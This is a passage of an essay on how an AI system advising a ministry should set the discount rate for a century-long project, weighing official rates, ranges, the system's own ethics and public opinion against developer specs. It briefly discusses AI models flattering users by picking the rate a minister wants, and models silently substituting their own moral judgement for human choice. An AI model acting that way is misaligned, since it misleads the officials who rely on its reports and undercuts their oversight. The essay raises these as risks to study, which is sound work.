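A system that cannot get an answer, or is unsure who should give it, can report results for several rates along with the switching value. If the official rate is 2 percent, the system could begin the ministry's report by explaining that the benefits at that rate are worth 0.68 billion, less than the project costs, and that the project would be worthwhile at any rate below the switching value of 1.61 percent. This gives the minister a usable answer and shows her what it depends on. Members of parliament and journalists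 who disagree with her about how much weight to give later generations can use the same report to see what follows from their own views.

The main objection is that somebody has to pick the range, and whoever does so can decide the outcome:

| Range in the report | What the ministry sees |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1.5% | The project passes at every rate |
| 1% to 3% | The verdict depends on the rate |
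| 2% to 7% | The project fails at every rate |

All three ranges could look reasonable to a reader who had never heard of Stern or Nordhaus. The first and last would even make the advice look robust. Manski lists "conflating science and advocacy" (choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion) among the practices that produce unjustified certainty in policy analysis. Analysts can choose a range this way as easily as a single number.

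An AI system could follow DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, who used a range of discount rates meant to cover those in the literature and to represent normative disagreement as well as uncertainty. Taking the range from the literature limits the system's discretion, but it lets economists who publish on discounting largely decide which views count. The ends of the range matter less when the system only reports results across it than when it uses minimax regret to choose a policy. In DeCanio and colleagues' minimax-regret calculation, the lowest rate largely determined which policy they selected.

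A better reply is that the switching value does not depend on the range. The project breaks even at 1.61 percent whether the report covers rates up to 3 percent or up to 7. The ministry still needs help judging whether 1.61 percent is high or low, so the system can say who has used lower and higher rates. Stern's 1.4 percent is a little lower, while the economists' median, the UK Treasury's rate and Nordhaus's rate are higher. A minister can look up the reasons for these rates, which she could not do if the system had only called one range "plausible".

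An AI analyst cannot give every setting the same treatment. A report with a range for each of 100 settings would be honest but useless, and Askell and colleagues explicitly do not want "hedge-everything" help from Claude. The analyst has to lead with one result and the few choices most likely to reverse it. Selecting those choices takes judgement, but a reader can check that judgement much more easily than an undisclosed choice of discount rate.

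### Let the system use its own ethical judgement

The case for letting the system choose the rate begins with the other methods, none of which is neutral. An official rate may reflect the views of people who never considered a hundred-year project. Deferring to the ministry lets people alive today decide, and they will pay for the project but mostly won't benefit from it. An AI system may also know the arguments about δ and η better than anyone in the ministry. If those arguments clearly favour a low δ, a system that uses a higher one just because someone expects it is helping to produce bad advice.

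Anthropic's approach partly supports this position. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, and rank being ethical above being helpful. They hope Claude will be ethical in a way that people from many traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But such people disagree about δ and η, so a system that meets this standard could defend several discount rates for the ministry's project.

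A system that is unsure between Stern and Nordhaus might average their discount factors, as Weitzman did. With equal weights, the avoided damage is worth 0.63 billion and the project fails. It passes only if the system puts more than 81 percent of the weight on Stern's rate. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum who wrote about discounting) and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral views from combining people's preferences. Averaging over the system's own moral doubts combines moral views, so the ministry should not treat the result as a compromise between the people the project affects.

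The strongest objection to this position is scale. A human analyst who dislikes discounting influences only the reports she writes. If 1,000 public bodies asked the same AI system about projects like the ministry's, moving its preferred rate from 2 to 1.4 percent would turn 1,000 rejections into approvals and redirect a trillion in spending. Human analysts' mistakes would differ and some would cancel out, but copies of one model can make the same choice every time, as Gao and Xiao found with measures of market efficiency.

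OpenAI rejects this kind of independence. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models should not pursue humanity's benefit on their own, because the company would then be ruling on moral questions. Mowshowitz quotes a warning in the current Model Spec that comes close to the ministry's case. It says that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement.

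A defender of this position could answer that the other methods also spread one choice across many decisions. If every copy of a system uses 3 percent because an official circular specifies it, the results are just as uniform. This is true, but governments can change an official rate openly, and outsiders can look it up. A rate that emerges from a model's training may change with the next version without anyone deciding to change it.

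The word "privately" suggests a more modest version, in which the system gives the result at the official rate and then argues for a different one under a heading that marks this as its own view. Broome thinks economists should contribute to public debate in much this way. But a system's argument for 1.4 percent might appear in 1,000 internal memos that no critic ever reads. Open advice is much better than a silent choice, but it could face the kind of criticism the Stern Review received only if developers published the rates their systems favour and the reasons for them.

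### Let society decide, through the AI

A designer might have the system learn what society as a whole thinks about later generations, to avoid relying on the system's own ethics or its developer's. Seth Baum considers this kind of proposal for AI in general and finds that it raises the same three questions he had asked about discounting: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

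They cannot "let the AI figure it out", because a system needs some answer to all three before it can start collecting views. Baum compares this to elections. Women first gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere when men voted to give it to them, so the result depended on who could already vote. Similarly, an AI system could survey the public about whether to count people who will be alive in 2126, but it could only survey people alive now.

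Baum concludes that this weakens the case for following society's views and strengthens the case for building in an ethical view directly. The first conclusion is convincing as a reply to anyone who hopes to avoid ethics altogether. The second doesn't quite follow for a ministry's analyst, because the three questions are also reasons to leave the decision with a body that citizens can hold to account. Baum also notes that when designers build in a view themselves, only the designers' ethics count.

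A system that followed public opinion would also attract people who wanted to influence it. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that interested groups could change whose values such a system counts, or how it counts them. If many ministries relied on one system, an oil company or an environmental group could gain more from shifting its discount rate by half a percentage point than from years of lobbying over individual projects.

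### What the developers' rules settle

OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight. A missing discount rate is one such situation. According to Mowshowitz, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the different readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also warn users about a choice they may regret, then let them make it.

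An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific about assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Guidelines are the weakest of OpenAI's rules, and a model can set them aside if the context suggests the user would want it to. The same list includes a rule to assume an objective point of view. That rule would stop a model from presenting Stern's ethics as fact, but it does not determine a discount rate, because there is no objective number for how much people in 2126 should count.

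Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug in a program, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way.

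These rules are fairly clear in the ministry's case. The AI analyst should use the official rate if there is one, point out that a rate below 1.61 percent would change the verdict, and consult the ministry if it is available. If the ministry insists on 5.5 percent, the analyst can explain its objection but should run the calculation. The rules give much less guidance when there is no official rate and nobody is available to answer, which is when the analyst's own judgement matters most.

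Published rules are also only statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between such documents and how models behave. Its example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. A model with that fault might pick whichever discount rate gives a minister the answer she hopes for. Since nobody has tested whether models disclose such a choice, a ministry should not infer from the rules that they will.

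### Can the ministry decide the ethics and leave the rest to the system?

Asking the ministry and reporting a range both work best if the system can separate the ethical part of the problem from the factual part. The ministry would then supply δ and η, and the system would forecast growth. The ministry's project shows how far this goes:

| Ethical settings | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of the avoided damage |
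|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's (δ of 0.1%, η of 1) | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.23 billion |
| Stern's | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.91 billion |
| Nordhaus's in 2007 (δ of 1.5%, η of 2) | 2% | 5.5% | 0.02 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 0% | 1.5% | 1.12 billion |

The project fails under Stern's ethics if growth is 1.6 percent, the median forecast of the economists surveyed, and passes under Nordhaus's if growth stops. A minister who has settled her views on later generations may therefore still not know whether to spend the billion, because the answer also depends on a growth forecast, which the system will supply.

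The system can at least show the two parts separately. It can tell a minister who shares Stern's ethics that she should approve the project if she expects growth below about 1.5 percent. But choosing a forecast on incomplete evidence also involves deciding which mistake would be worse, as Rudner and Douglas argued. If the system forecasts growth of 1.6 percent and actual growth is 0.5 percent, people in 2126 will be much poorer than expected and will wish the ministry had approved the project. The ministry can set δ and η, but it can't make every such judgement for the system.

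Nordhaus's point about alternative investments applies here too, so the system should ask what will happen to the billion if the ministry rejects the project. If the money would go into a fund for the people who will suffer the damage, and the fund earned 2 percent a year, they would receive 7.4 billion in 2126, which is more than the damage. If the ministry would spend the money on pensions instead, choosing the discount rate is again an ethical question.

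### How often the choice matters

There seems to be no published count of how often a value choice reverses the conclusion of a public appraisal, but the table of required damage roughly shows when it can. The choice between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's matters for a ten-year project only if the avoided damage is between 1.15 and 1.73 times the cost. For a hundred-year project, the range is 4.1 to 245 times the cost. An analyst will therefore routinely need to raise discounting with an agency that plans sea walls or stores nuclear waste, but seldom with a transport department that mostly resurfaces roads.

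How often the discount rate changes an appraisal's result should affect which method a ministry prefers. If it changes one result in a hundred, the system can ask the minister each time, and the minister will probably take the question seriously. If it changes half of them, asking each time is wasteful and would lead to inconsistent decisions. The ministry should then choose a rate once, publish it, and tell the system to report only the cases where another rate would change the result.

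It also matters how close the decision is. At 2 percent, the ministry's project loses 0.32 billion in present value. If the right rate is 1.4 percent, rejecting the project means losing 0.23 billion. At 0.5 percent, rejecting it would be a much larger mistake, since the avoided damage would be worth 3.03 billion.

### People who are nobody's principal

Most of the people who will suffer the 5 billion of damage are not born yet, so they cannot instruct the system, and the ministry doesn't have to face them at an election. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals from others whose interests it should take into account. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI similarly includes attention to the circumstances of those affected in what it calls care. Both approaches give future people some protection, but neither establishes how much their interests should weigh against the ministry's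 wishes.

Some people think the ministry's wishes should decide the discount rate. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On this view, later generations matter only as much as voters care about them, and an AI system that gave them more weight would be overruling the public. Baum objects that later generations could vastly outnumber the people alive now, so a system that counts only present views could do future people an extreme injustice.

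His example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. One study he cites found that the car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13 percent. Passengers benefit from a faster trip, while everyone else bears the pollution. If the car learns only from passengers, it will tend to drive fast, even though nobody decided to ignore other people's interests. A policy system that learned only from the officials who use it could come to favour high discount rates in the same way.

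Nobody can survey people in 2126, so Baum suggests that someone alive today would have to speak for them as a proxy. This is a good way to make sure their interests are raised, but it does not produce a discount rate. If the billion would otherwise pay for present pensions, a proxy who considers only people in 2126 would want the ministry to spend it even to avoid one million of damage, because those people pay nothing. A proxy who considers only present taxpayers would refuse to spend anything. Somebody still has to weigh the two claims, and if each future person had one vote, the much larger future population would always win.

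An AI analyst can, without taking over that decision, describe the people who would suffer the 5 billion in damage, including where they are likely to live, how rich they will probably be, and whether they would lose income or their lives. It can also say that none of them had a part in choosing the discount rate. If the ministry then rejects the project, it will at least know who bears the loss. Whether an AI system should ever refuse to help with a plan that badly harms later people is a harder question, but the ministry's project is a poor case for refusing because the rate is disputed and the verdict is close.
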